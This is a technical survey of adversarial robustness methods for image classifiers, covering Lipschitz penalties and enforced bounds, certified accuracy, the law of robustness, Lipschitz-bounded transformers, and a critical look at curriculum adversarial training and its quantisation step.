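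*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied ELLE's measure to 10,000 ImageNet images. Networks trained with a gradient penalty or with adversarial training had errors on this measure about a hundred times smaller than an ordinary network's. Adversarial training gave the smaller error of the two and was more robust. Penalising the gradient at the image therefore also reduces the curvature of the loss around it to some extent, even though the penalty doesn't measure curvature.

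### FGSM-LAW: a slope penalty for single-step training

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, return to a first-order penalty. Their method, FGSM-LAW, compares the network's outputs at the random start x + η and at the attacked image x + δ:

$$R=\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2+\|f_F(x+\delta)-f_F(x+\eta)\|_2^2}{\|\delta-\eta\|_2^2}$$

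f gives the scores and f_F the network's internal features. Each part is the square of an output change divided by an input change, so it is a lower bound on the square of a local Lipschitz constant. The regulariser needs no second derivatives and, unlike the curvature penalties, is large for a steep loss even if that loss is perfectly linear. Still, of the four methods compared in Jia and colleagues' plots, it produced the most linear loss along the attack direction.

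The full method has two further components. Cutout blanks out part of each training image. Auto weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, which flattens the loss with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, and skips updates in which the attack barely lowers accuracy. The ablation used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last row, for ordinary PGD adversarial training, comes from the paper's main comparison. Accuracies are in per cent:

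| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | C&W | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 86.82 | 44.23 | 45.89 | 42.37 | 51 |
| + slope penalty | 82.97 | 54.29 | 50.41 | 48.05 | 73 |
| + slope penalty, Cutout | 82.55 | 55.08 | 50.69 | 48.63 | 80 |
| + slope penalty, averaging | 82.56 | 55.64 | 51.22 | 48.80 | 74 |
| + all three | 81.34 | 56.36 | 51.40 | 49.22 | 81 |
| PGD training | 82.65 | 52.27 | 51.28 | 48.93 | 265 |

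The penalty accounts for 5.7 of the 6.9 points gained under AutoAttack. The baseline had not collapsed, so the gain goes beyond preventing catastrophic overfitting. However, clean accuracy falls by 3.9 points. In the same paper's main comparison, GradAlign reached 42.63% under AutoAttack in 178 minutes, which made it far less robust and far slower than FGSM-LAW.

FGSM-LAW is less sensitive to its regularisation weight than GradAlign or ELLE. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.71% and 49.22% as the weight varied from 8 to 18. But that 0.51-point range is wider than the full method's 0.29-point lead over PGD training, and Jia and colleagues chose the weight using test results. FGSM-LAW and PGD training are therefore best regarded as equally robust on this network, though FGSM-LAW takes less than a third of the time. On ImageNet at 4/255, FGSM-LAW took 62 hours and PGD training took 211,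 but FGSM-LAW's AutoAttack accuracy was lower, at 30.1% compared with 35.0%.

Jia and colleagues' use of AutoAttack matters because the penalty weakens PGD more than it strengthens the network. The penalty raises accuracy by 10.1 points under PGD-50 but by only 5.7 under AutoAttack, and the gap in accuracy between the two tests widens from 1.9 to 6.2 points. If PGD-50 had been the only test, the full method would have appeared to beat PGD training by 4.1 points.

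## What a small Lipschitz constant can and cannot guarantee

A Lipschitz penalty discourages steep regions but does not rule them out, because it is only one term in the loss. A steep region remains after training whenever flattening it would raise the classification loss by more than it would lower the penalty term. A robustness certificate needs a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which most of the penalties described so far do not provide.

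### Penalties and enforced bounds

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, its embedding. The classifier picks the class whose prototype, an example image, has the nearest embedding. If the prediction cannot change until the embedding has moved by more than ε, and the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then no perturbation of length ε/L or less can change the prediction.

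To keep L low, they add Gaussian noise η to each training image and penalise the network φ if the embedding moves more than L times as far as the image did:

$$\sum_i\Big[\|\phi(x_i+\eta_i)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2-L^2\|\eta_i\|_2^2\Big]_+$$

The subscript + sets negative values to zero. The theorem requires the limit to hold for every perturbation up to length ε/L, but the penalty covers only one random perturbation per image at each update. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not guarantee a particular constant. With a target of 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit on MNIST and 95% did on CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 0.081. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10 cut violations from 100% to 40% but also lowered clean accuracy from 78.1% to 67.0%.

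Even a violation rate of zero would prove little, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the steepest slope, which an attacker uses.

The robustness results were mixed. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while every network without the penalty had close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.194 with or without the penalty. Khan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. They report that in early experiments they included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, an easy mistake to make, and that this made the networks look much more robust than they were.

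An enforced bound holds for any weights that training can reach. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to enforce one. The first computes each layer's matrix from free parameters θ with a formula whose result always satisfies the bound, such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, this matrix is a rotation, and training changes only the angle. The second keeps the weights themselves orthogonal by restricting each update to the set of orthogonal matrices. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so every layer has norm 1, and so does their product. The margin divided by √2 is then a safe radius, which can be computed with a single forward pass.

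Any ordinary convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and computing an upper bound on it after training gives a valid certificate, though often a tiny one. If the training loss penalises that upper bound, the certificate can grow. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, do this for regression networks with one hidden layer. A penalty on noisy samples or on gradients at the training images does not act on a proven bound, so the bound computed after training may stay too large for a useful certificate.

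A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the network also has a margin between its class scores. A network that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero but can't classify anything. A certificate also doesn't imply that the prediction is correct, because a wrong prediction with a large margin stays the same throughout the safe radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly classified images whose safe radius covers the perturbation budget.

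### From ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ budgets

Spectral norms give certificates for ℓ2 budgets, but most robustness tests use ℓ∞. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, which is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072. With a margin of 2, the safe radius 2/(√2·L) exceeds 1.74 only if L is below about 0.81. Larger images require a smaller L for the same margin. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of ℓ2 length up to 6.09, and L would have to be below 0.23.

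On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 converts to a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the same kind of conversion for randomised smoothing, an alternative technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

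After the conversion, much of the guarantee covers changes that no attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could make. For example, switching three colour values from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, so it falls inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. A network may be safe against every permitted ℓ∞ change and still fail to get a certificate because of changes like these.

Measuring the constant in the ℓ∞ norm throughout avoids the problem. The safe radius becomes the margin divided by 2L, so a margin of 2 covers 8/255 whenever L is below about 32. A linear layer's norm is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, but multiplying these norms can greatly overstate the constant, even for very simple functions.

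### Whether a bounded network can fit the data

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, start from the function |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each row of the first layer has an absolute sum of 1, but the second layer adds the two units, so its row sum is 2. The product of the two layers' row sums is therefore 2.

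They prove that no other ReLU network does better. The proof uses the total change in a one-variable function's slope plus the absolute slopes at its two ends. This quantity is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x| and 2|w| for a straight line of slope w. ReLU never increases it, and for a sum of functions it is at most the total of their individual quantities. A network whose layer norms multiply to k can therefore reach at most 2k, so |x| needs k to be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners needs k to be at least 10, though its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

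Penalising the product of layer norms during training penalises bends in the function as well as steepness. In Huster and colleagues' MNIST experiments, increasing the penalty at first enlarged the certified region, but further increases only lowered clean accuracy. The same happened on the training images, which suggests underfitting. Their extension of the theorem to the ℓ2 norm is less secure because it assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. In their own example, |x|, the first layer has a largest row sum of 1 and a spectral norm of 1.41. The product of the spectral norms for |x| is still 2, the same as the product of the largest row sums.

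The objection is to how the constant is bounded. Huster and colleagues say that a small constant does not itself prevent a good fit. They prove that if images of different classes are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly under any perturbation smaller than c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in the ℓ∞ norm, which would allow robustness to perturbations of up to about 50/255. But the function in the proof is built around the individual examples and would probably generalise poorly.

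One way to get a tighter bound, discussed by Huster and colleagues, is to treat two layers together and take the largest slope over all patterns of active hidden units. For |x|, one active unit gives a slope of 1 or −1 and two give a slope of 0, so the bound is exactly 1. The bound is still loose for other functions because it includes patterns that no input can produce. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduces a bound for deep networks that is provably tighter than the product of layer norms, but notes that any global constant can be conservative.

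The other option is to change the architecture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines orthogonal matrices with an activation function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The function that required a bound of 2 in a ReLU network has a bound of 1 in this architecture.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer designs do fit better under a fixed bound. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks, including BRONet, a 2025 design that also uses orthogonal layers. The certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 budgets, in per cent:

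| Network | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

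Clean accuracy without extra data rose by more than ten points in five years. Adding images from a diffusion model helped about as much. Without those images, a larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

A network trained on the same generated images with a penalty on its computed Lipschitz bound reached 78.1% at 36/255, almost the same as BRONet. Building the bound into the layers therefore seems to matter less for accuracy than making the bound tight and including it in the training objective.

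On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet had reached 40.7% with generated images and far fewer parameters. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, with 41.0% clean accuracy.

The 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable to the 75.28% that the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reached under AutoAttack, because the attackers may change the image by very different amounts. A change of ℓ2 length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.65 brightness levels, whereas AutoAttack may move each by 8, so its largest allowed change is about twelve times as long.

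Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. For the same network, norm and budget, true robust accuracy lies between the two.

### Local constants and robust accuracy

A global Lipschitz bound has to hold for every possible input, but attacks only matter near real images. Yang and colleagues asked whether real images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and locally smooth. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 from a test image to a training image. Perturbing both images in a pair with a budget of 0.031 each would close at most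 0.062 of that gap. SVHN also had enough separation once they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of length up to r. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the image's distance from that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of length r changes each score by at most 1, so the correct class still scores at most 1 and the others at least 1.

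Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to these datasets. Tsipras and colleagues' example does not meet the separation condition because its classes overlap. However, Yang and colleagues' construction assumes that the distance from any image to the whole of each class is known. A finite training set does not provide that distance, so the theorem does not show how hard such a classifier is to learn.

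To measure the local smoothness of trained networks, they used

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

and searched for each maximum with ten PGD-like steps. The search can miss the steepest direction, so the result is an estimate from below. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | Local constant |
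|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Local linearity (LLR) | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 20.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

Robust self-training minimises a weighted sum of clean and robust losses, and here it used only labelled images. Smoother networks were generally more robust, but the Lipschitz constant does not reliably predict the robustness of an individual network. The gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, yet TRADES is twice as robust. One likely reason is that robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant, and the constant alone leaves out the margin. The LLR network was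 also far less robust than the one Qin and colleagues trained, so the ranking partly reflects the settings used by Yang and colleagues, who were not trying to get the best from each method.

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the Lipschitz constant by 42% and raised robust accuracy by two points, but lowered clean accuracy by one point. On the other two datasets, reducing the constant further no longer improved robust accuracy. The same change in β lowered the constant from 397 to 201 on a subset of ImageNet, and robust accuracy fell from 82.3% to 82.1%. On MNIST, with the smaller of two networks, the constant fell from 7.8 to 2.9 and robust accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7%.

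The smoothest networks also generalised poorly. PGD training on CIFAR-10 left a gap of 50 percentage points between robust accuracy on training and test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered its Lipschitz constant to 8.1. But it did not improve the robust accuracy of PGD training, and it raised that network's constant from 26.2 to 31.6.

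Certificates need an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which Yang and colleagues' search can't provide. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes one by using the narrower range of slopes that hidden units have in a small region of inputs. The slope of a ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1 over all inputs, but near a particular image many units are certain to stay on or off, which fixes their slopes at 1 or 0. The algorithm narrows these ranges layer by layer and solves a small optimisation problem at each layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth.

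The resulting bounds are strict and much tighter than global ones. In very small regions, they approach the norm of the Jacobian, which is the exact local constant in the limit. The method applies to feedforward networks, and its certificates hold only within the region analysed. It could in principle measure how much a penalty has flattened such a network.

### The law of robustness

Model size also limits how smooth a fit can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters. If the network fits the training labels better than their noise level by a margin ε, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

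$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The labels must contain some noise, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function of many variables is almost constant over most inputs. To fit below the noise level, a function must match random errors in the labels. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L does so with probability at most about exp(−ε²nd/L²), again ignoring constants. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them matches the noise, p must be at least about ε²nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

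Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. With 10 million parameters, the square root of n·d divided by the number of parameters is 3.9, and quadrupling the number of parameters halves it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the theorem with an explicit factor of 1/512, which would reduce 3.9 to less than 0.01. The law therefore describes how smoothness scales with model size, but is much too weak to predict the Lipschitz constant of a particular network. It also does not apply to networks that stop training before they fit the noise, and it does not guarantee that training a larger network will find a smooth fit.

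*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry condition and obtains a lower bound that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound hardly depends on the number of images.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, that is, whether low robust loss in training carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a connection for squared loss. If the clean training loss is R, an attacker with ℓ2 budget ρ can raise it to at most (√R + Lρ)². The test loss cannot fall below the noise level σ², so the gap between robust test and training loss is at least

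$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\right)^2$$

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04 and the gap is at least 0.21. So a network that fits noise smoothly can be very robust on its training data and still do badly on new data.

They use this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d) with or without an attacker. Among functions with small loss, the bound depends on the attack budget ρ and the number of examples. These proofs concern classes of functions and do not establish that lowering a network's Lipschitz constant improves its robust test accuracy.

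### What a bound costs transformers

Transformers are harder to bound because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer averages its inputs with weights that depend on products of those inputs, so its sensitivity can grow without limit as the inputs grow.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant by rescaling the attention scores, replacing each residual sum with a weighted average, removing layer normalisation and limiting the norms of the weight matrices after every update. With 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10, their model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. They matched the baseline only by loosening the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and training on four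 times as much text.

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify robustness, but the model is probably far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the baseline. Limiting the weights also kept training stable without the usual normalisation layers.

Small models lose less performance under a tight Lipschitz bound. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 reached a lower validation loss than a public baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though that baseline may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% clean accuracy. The network with a bound of 15.2 stayed accurate under larger ℓ2 attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619, but the two used different optimisers as well as different constraints.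 Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

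## Raising the number of attack steps in stages

Curricula change the attack instead of the loss. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (CAT), Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) start with clean images and add PGD steps one at a time. They wanted to prevent robust overfitting, which they noticed two years before Rice and colleagues documented it in detail. When Cai and colleagues ran ordinary PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer ResNet, robust test accuracy peaked at about 45% and then fell. They attributed the drop to using a strong attack from the first epoch.

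### Lessons and the rule that ends them

CAT divides training into lessons numbered from 0 to K. Lesson 0 uses the original images, and lesson l uses examples from PGD(l), an attack with l steps. On CIFAR-10, K is 7 and the budget is 8/255. On SVHN, K is 10 and the budget is 12/255.

After each epoch of lesson l, the algorithm attacks a set V of validation images with every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(l). It then computes the share of images that the network f classifies correctly under all of them:

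$$A_l=\frac{1}{|V|}\,\Big|\big\{(x,y)\in V:\ f(\mathrm{PGD}_i(x))=y\ \text{ for every } i=0,\dots,l\big\}\Big|$$

When this accuracy has not risen for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the weights from the best epoch and begins the next lesson. For example, if accuracy in lesson 3 peaks at the lesson's 14th epoch, the algorithm trains until the 24th, restores the weights from the 14th and moves on to four-step attacks.

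Bai and colleagues say that curricula shorten training. If all eight lessons on CIFAR-10 lasted equally long, the average epoch would use 3.5 attack steps and take as much computation as 4.5 ordinary epochs, compared with 8 for seven-step training. But the validation rule discards the last ten epochs of every lesson, which together take as much computation as 45 epochs of seven-step training. Validation also takes a lot of computation. PGD(3) and PGD(7) use different step sizes, so the algorithm has to run each attack separately, and in lesson 7 that takes 28 gradient steps per validation image after every epoch. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, count this overhead among CAT's main drawbacks.

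### Finer steps, not longer attacks

Cai and colleagues' PGD(k) starts at the original image, whereas Mądry and colleagues' attack starts at a random point near it. Each of PGD(k)'s k steps has size ε/k. With k = 7 and a budget of 8/255, a step moves a pixel by about 1.14 brightness levels. Seven steps cover 8 levels, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If one step goes the other way, the pixel ends 5.7 levels from its starting value. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of 2 levels cover 14, so a pixel that first moves the wrong way can still reach the edge.

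Adding steps to PGD(k) therefore makes each step smaller without lengthening the total path. PGD(1) is FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so lesson 1 already uses full-size perturbations. Those in later lessons are, if anything, smaller on average.

Shi and Liu's *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* makes a theoretical argument for curricula. It bounds the robust error by a sum that includes how far the adversarial examples shift between training updates, and concludes that small perturbations help early on. It treats limiting the number of steps as one way to limit the size of the perturbation. That doesn't hold for CAT, which jumps from no perturbation in lesson 0 to the full budget in lesson 1. The paper's experiments tested a different curriculum, Friendly Adversarial Training, which stops the attack early on individual images. *Adversarial Training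 in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) raises ε gradually and keeps the number of steps fixed, which is closer to what the theory supports.

More steps don't reliably produce a stronger attack. Croce and Hein found that attacks with fixed step sizes level off, and Wang and colleagues point out that extra steps may also overshoot a good adversarial example. Wang and colleagues trained networks against attacks with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found almost no difference in final robustness, probably because 12 such steps are enough to cross the permitted region. When they trained with a step-count curriculum, examples made with the same number of steps varied widely in how far the attack had converged, which they measured with a criterion called FOSC.

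Without a random start, each attack also produces only one perturbation per image for given weights, so a network can learn to classify the image correctly under that perturbation and remain vulnerable to others. Cai and colleagues saw this with plain adversarial training on SVHN, using a 161-layer DenseNet and PGD(10). The network reached 88% accuracy under PGD(10) but only 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). For their comparison, they instead picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under a range of attacks, which scored 40.38% on the test images.

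CAT's validation rule would not catch catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM jumps while robustness to multi-step attacks collapses. This can happen in lesson 1, which is FGSM training without a random start. Because validation never uses an attack with more steps than the current lesson, CAT would record the jump as an improvement and keep the collapsed weights.

### Forgetting and batch mixing

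Cai and colleagues noticed that networks lost their resistance to earlier attacks as the lessons advanced, which they call catastrophic forgetting. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD(6) and PGD(7) by the end of lesson 7. During lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD(6) dropped below 10%.

A network that resisted every perturbation within the budget could not forget in this way, because PGD(6) and PGD(9) have the same budget. Another warning sign is that an attack with fewer steps succeeds where one with more steps fails. The accuracy of almost 100% is also suspicious, since an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 95.66% of clean SVHN test images correctly. PGD uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

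Cai and colleagues' remedy is batch mixing. In lesson l, each batch contains equal numbers of examples from PGD(0) to PGD(l), so the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\mathrm{PGD}_i(x),y)\big]$$

In lesson 7, each batch of 200 contains 25 clean images and 25 images for each number of attack steps from one to seven. This reduces the average number of attack steps per image from 7 to 3.5.

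Mixing prevents forgetting. On SVHN, the ResNet-50's accuracy under all attacks from PGD(0) to PGD(10) rose from 10.72% to 79.02%. But under a wider set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, the same kind of network scored 0.43%.

### Rounding the inputs at test time

CAT's last component is quantisation, which Cai and colleagues added because their networks failed against attacks stronger than those used in training. At test time, CAT rounds every pixel value to 4 bits, or 16 levels, before the image enters the network. Using fewer bits restricts the attacker more but also removes more detail from the image, and 4 bits worked best.

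Suppose the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255 on the usual brightness scale. A pixel of brightness 102 lies exactly on a level. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move it anywhere from 94 to 110, and it still rounds to 102. A pixel of brightness 100 also rounds to 102, unless the attacker lowers it to 93 or less, in which case it rounds to 85.

Cai and colleagues argue that this rounding leaves so few distinct images that a stronger attack will usually find one that a weaker attack has already found, so a network that has learned to handle the weaker attacks would handle the stronger one too. However, nearly all of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can round to either of two levels, which typically still gives the attacker more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Rounding can also magnify a change. For example, raising a pixel from 93 to 94 moves the network's input from 85 to 102.

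### The headline result and its parts

Cai and colleagues measured "empirical worst-case accuracy". An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack in a set containing PGD(k) with 1 to 100 steps, an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and black-box attacks. The black-box attacks compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and then try them on the network being evaluated.

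On CIFAR-10, CAT raised this accuracy from 46.18% to 69.27% with DenseNet-161 and from 45.39% to 65.93% with ResNet-50. Clean accuracy was 90.36% and 88.49% respectively, five to six points lower than with ordinary training. On SVHN, CAT's best score was 75.66%, compared with 40.38% for the best PGD-trained network.

The PGD-trained ResNet-50 baseline on SVHN was clearly broken. It scored 19.59%, the share of the digit 1 in the test set, so it had probably collapsed to predicting 1 for every image. Its score was still exactly 19.59% after quantisation, as expected for a network whose output doesn't depend on its input.

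The ablation shows where the gains on CIFAR-10 came from. These are accuracies of ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Training | PGD(0) to PGD(7) | All attacks | All attacks, inputs rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 45.78 | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 67.48 | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Batch mixing without a curriculum | – | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 73.36 | 2.85 | 65.93 |

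The curriculum alone made the network 4.3 points less robust than plain adversarial training, and adding batch mixing left it with almost no robustness. DenseNet-161 showed the same pattern, scoring 41.40% with the curriculum alone, 1.20% with mixing added, and 69.27% with both mixing and rounding. Cai and colleagues write that the basic curriculum saves training time but does not increase robustness.

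In their interpretation, each component solves a problem that the others leave open: the lessons avoid overfitting to a strong attack, mixing prevents forgetting, and quantisation extends the network's resistance to attacks it has not trained on. They defend the curriculum by noting that mixing and quantisation reach only 39.90% without it. The table is consistent with their interpretation. Quantisation helps most where training has produced high accuracy against PGD(0) to PGD(7) but little against longer attacks, and it brings accuracy under all attacks to within five to seven points of accuracy under the short ones.

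The table also fits a less favourable explanation, in which the network learned to resist a few specific attacks and rounding hampered the others. The quantiser acts only at test time, so the 2.85% and 65.93% figures should come from the same weights. For the higher figure to reflect real robustness, rounding the input would have to turn a network that fails on almost every image into one of the most robust of its time. The best plain PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues scored 53.42% under AutoAttack two years later.

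### Whether the quantiser blocked the attacks

A quantiser is a step function whose derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so an attack that differentiates through it gets no gradient and stays where it started. Athalye and colleagues overcame such defences by keeping the quantiser in the forward pass and treating it as the identity function when they computed the gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation alone is easy to break, but they don't specify how their own attacks took gradients through it.

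Rounding cannot have completely blocked the attacks. If every gradient had been zero, rounding would have raised the plain PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack close to its clean accuracy, but it added less than one point. Black-box attacks are unlikely to have kept the accuracy that low, because in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 such attacks lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy by less than one point. Surviving black-box attacks is therefore weak evidence that CAT is robust.

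A partial failure is more plausible. Suppose the attacks computed their perturbations on the network without the quantiser, and the rounding was applied afterwards. A long attack that depended on small, precise changes would lose many of them. For example, raising a pixel from 100 to 108 would have no effect, because both values round to 102. An attacker who took the quantiser's levels into account would concentrate on changes that cross a rounding boundary. Plain PGD training had left few weaknesses to small, precise changes, which would explain why rounding hardly helped it.

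Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, support the less favourable reading. They found that CAT suffers from gradient obfuscation, and they left it out of their comparison partly because its non-differentiable component complicates testing. They give no accuracy figures for it. The method labelled CAT20 in their tables, which scores 21.69% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, is Customized Adversarial Training, which is unrelated.

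The warning from Sitawarin and colleagues and the 2.85% result without rounding are good reasons not to treat the 69.27% accuracy as a measure of robustness. Neither paper reports a test with an attack adapted to the quantiser, so it is unknown how far the accuracy would fall under one.

### The curriculum without rounding

Wang and colleagues compared PGD adversarial training with a curriculum that gradually increases the number of attack steps. They don't mention batch mixing or quantisation when describing the curriculum, so their results probably reflect only the gradual increase in steps. Their training attack used a random start and a fixed step size of ε/4, which avoids some of the weaknesses of PGD(k).

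*Ignition Phase* reports a similar comparison with AutoAttack included. It describes CAT's lessons and the return to earlier weights, but it speaks of increasing the size of the perturbation in one place and the strength of the attack in another, so it is unclear exactly what its curriculum varied. All of these accuracies are for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Comparison | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
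|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, 2019 | PGD-AT | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 | – |
| Eight-layer network, 2019 | Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 | – |
| Wide ResNet, 2019 | PGD-AT | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 | – |
| Wide ResNet, 2019 | Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 | – |
| 2025 comparison | PGD-AT | 71.03 | 41.01 | 42.32 | 35.70 |
| 2025 comparison | Curriculum | 73.02 | 40.65 | 42.86 | 34.61 |

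Under PGD-20, the curriculum makes almost no difference in any of the three comparisons. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the wide ResNet loses 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points that Cai and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost with the curriculum alone. None of these networks' accuracies fell to near zero, so the failures in the ablation were probably due more to PGD(k) and batch mixing than to the gradual increase in steps.

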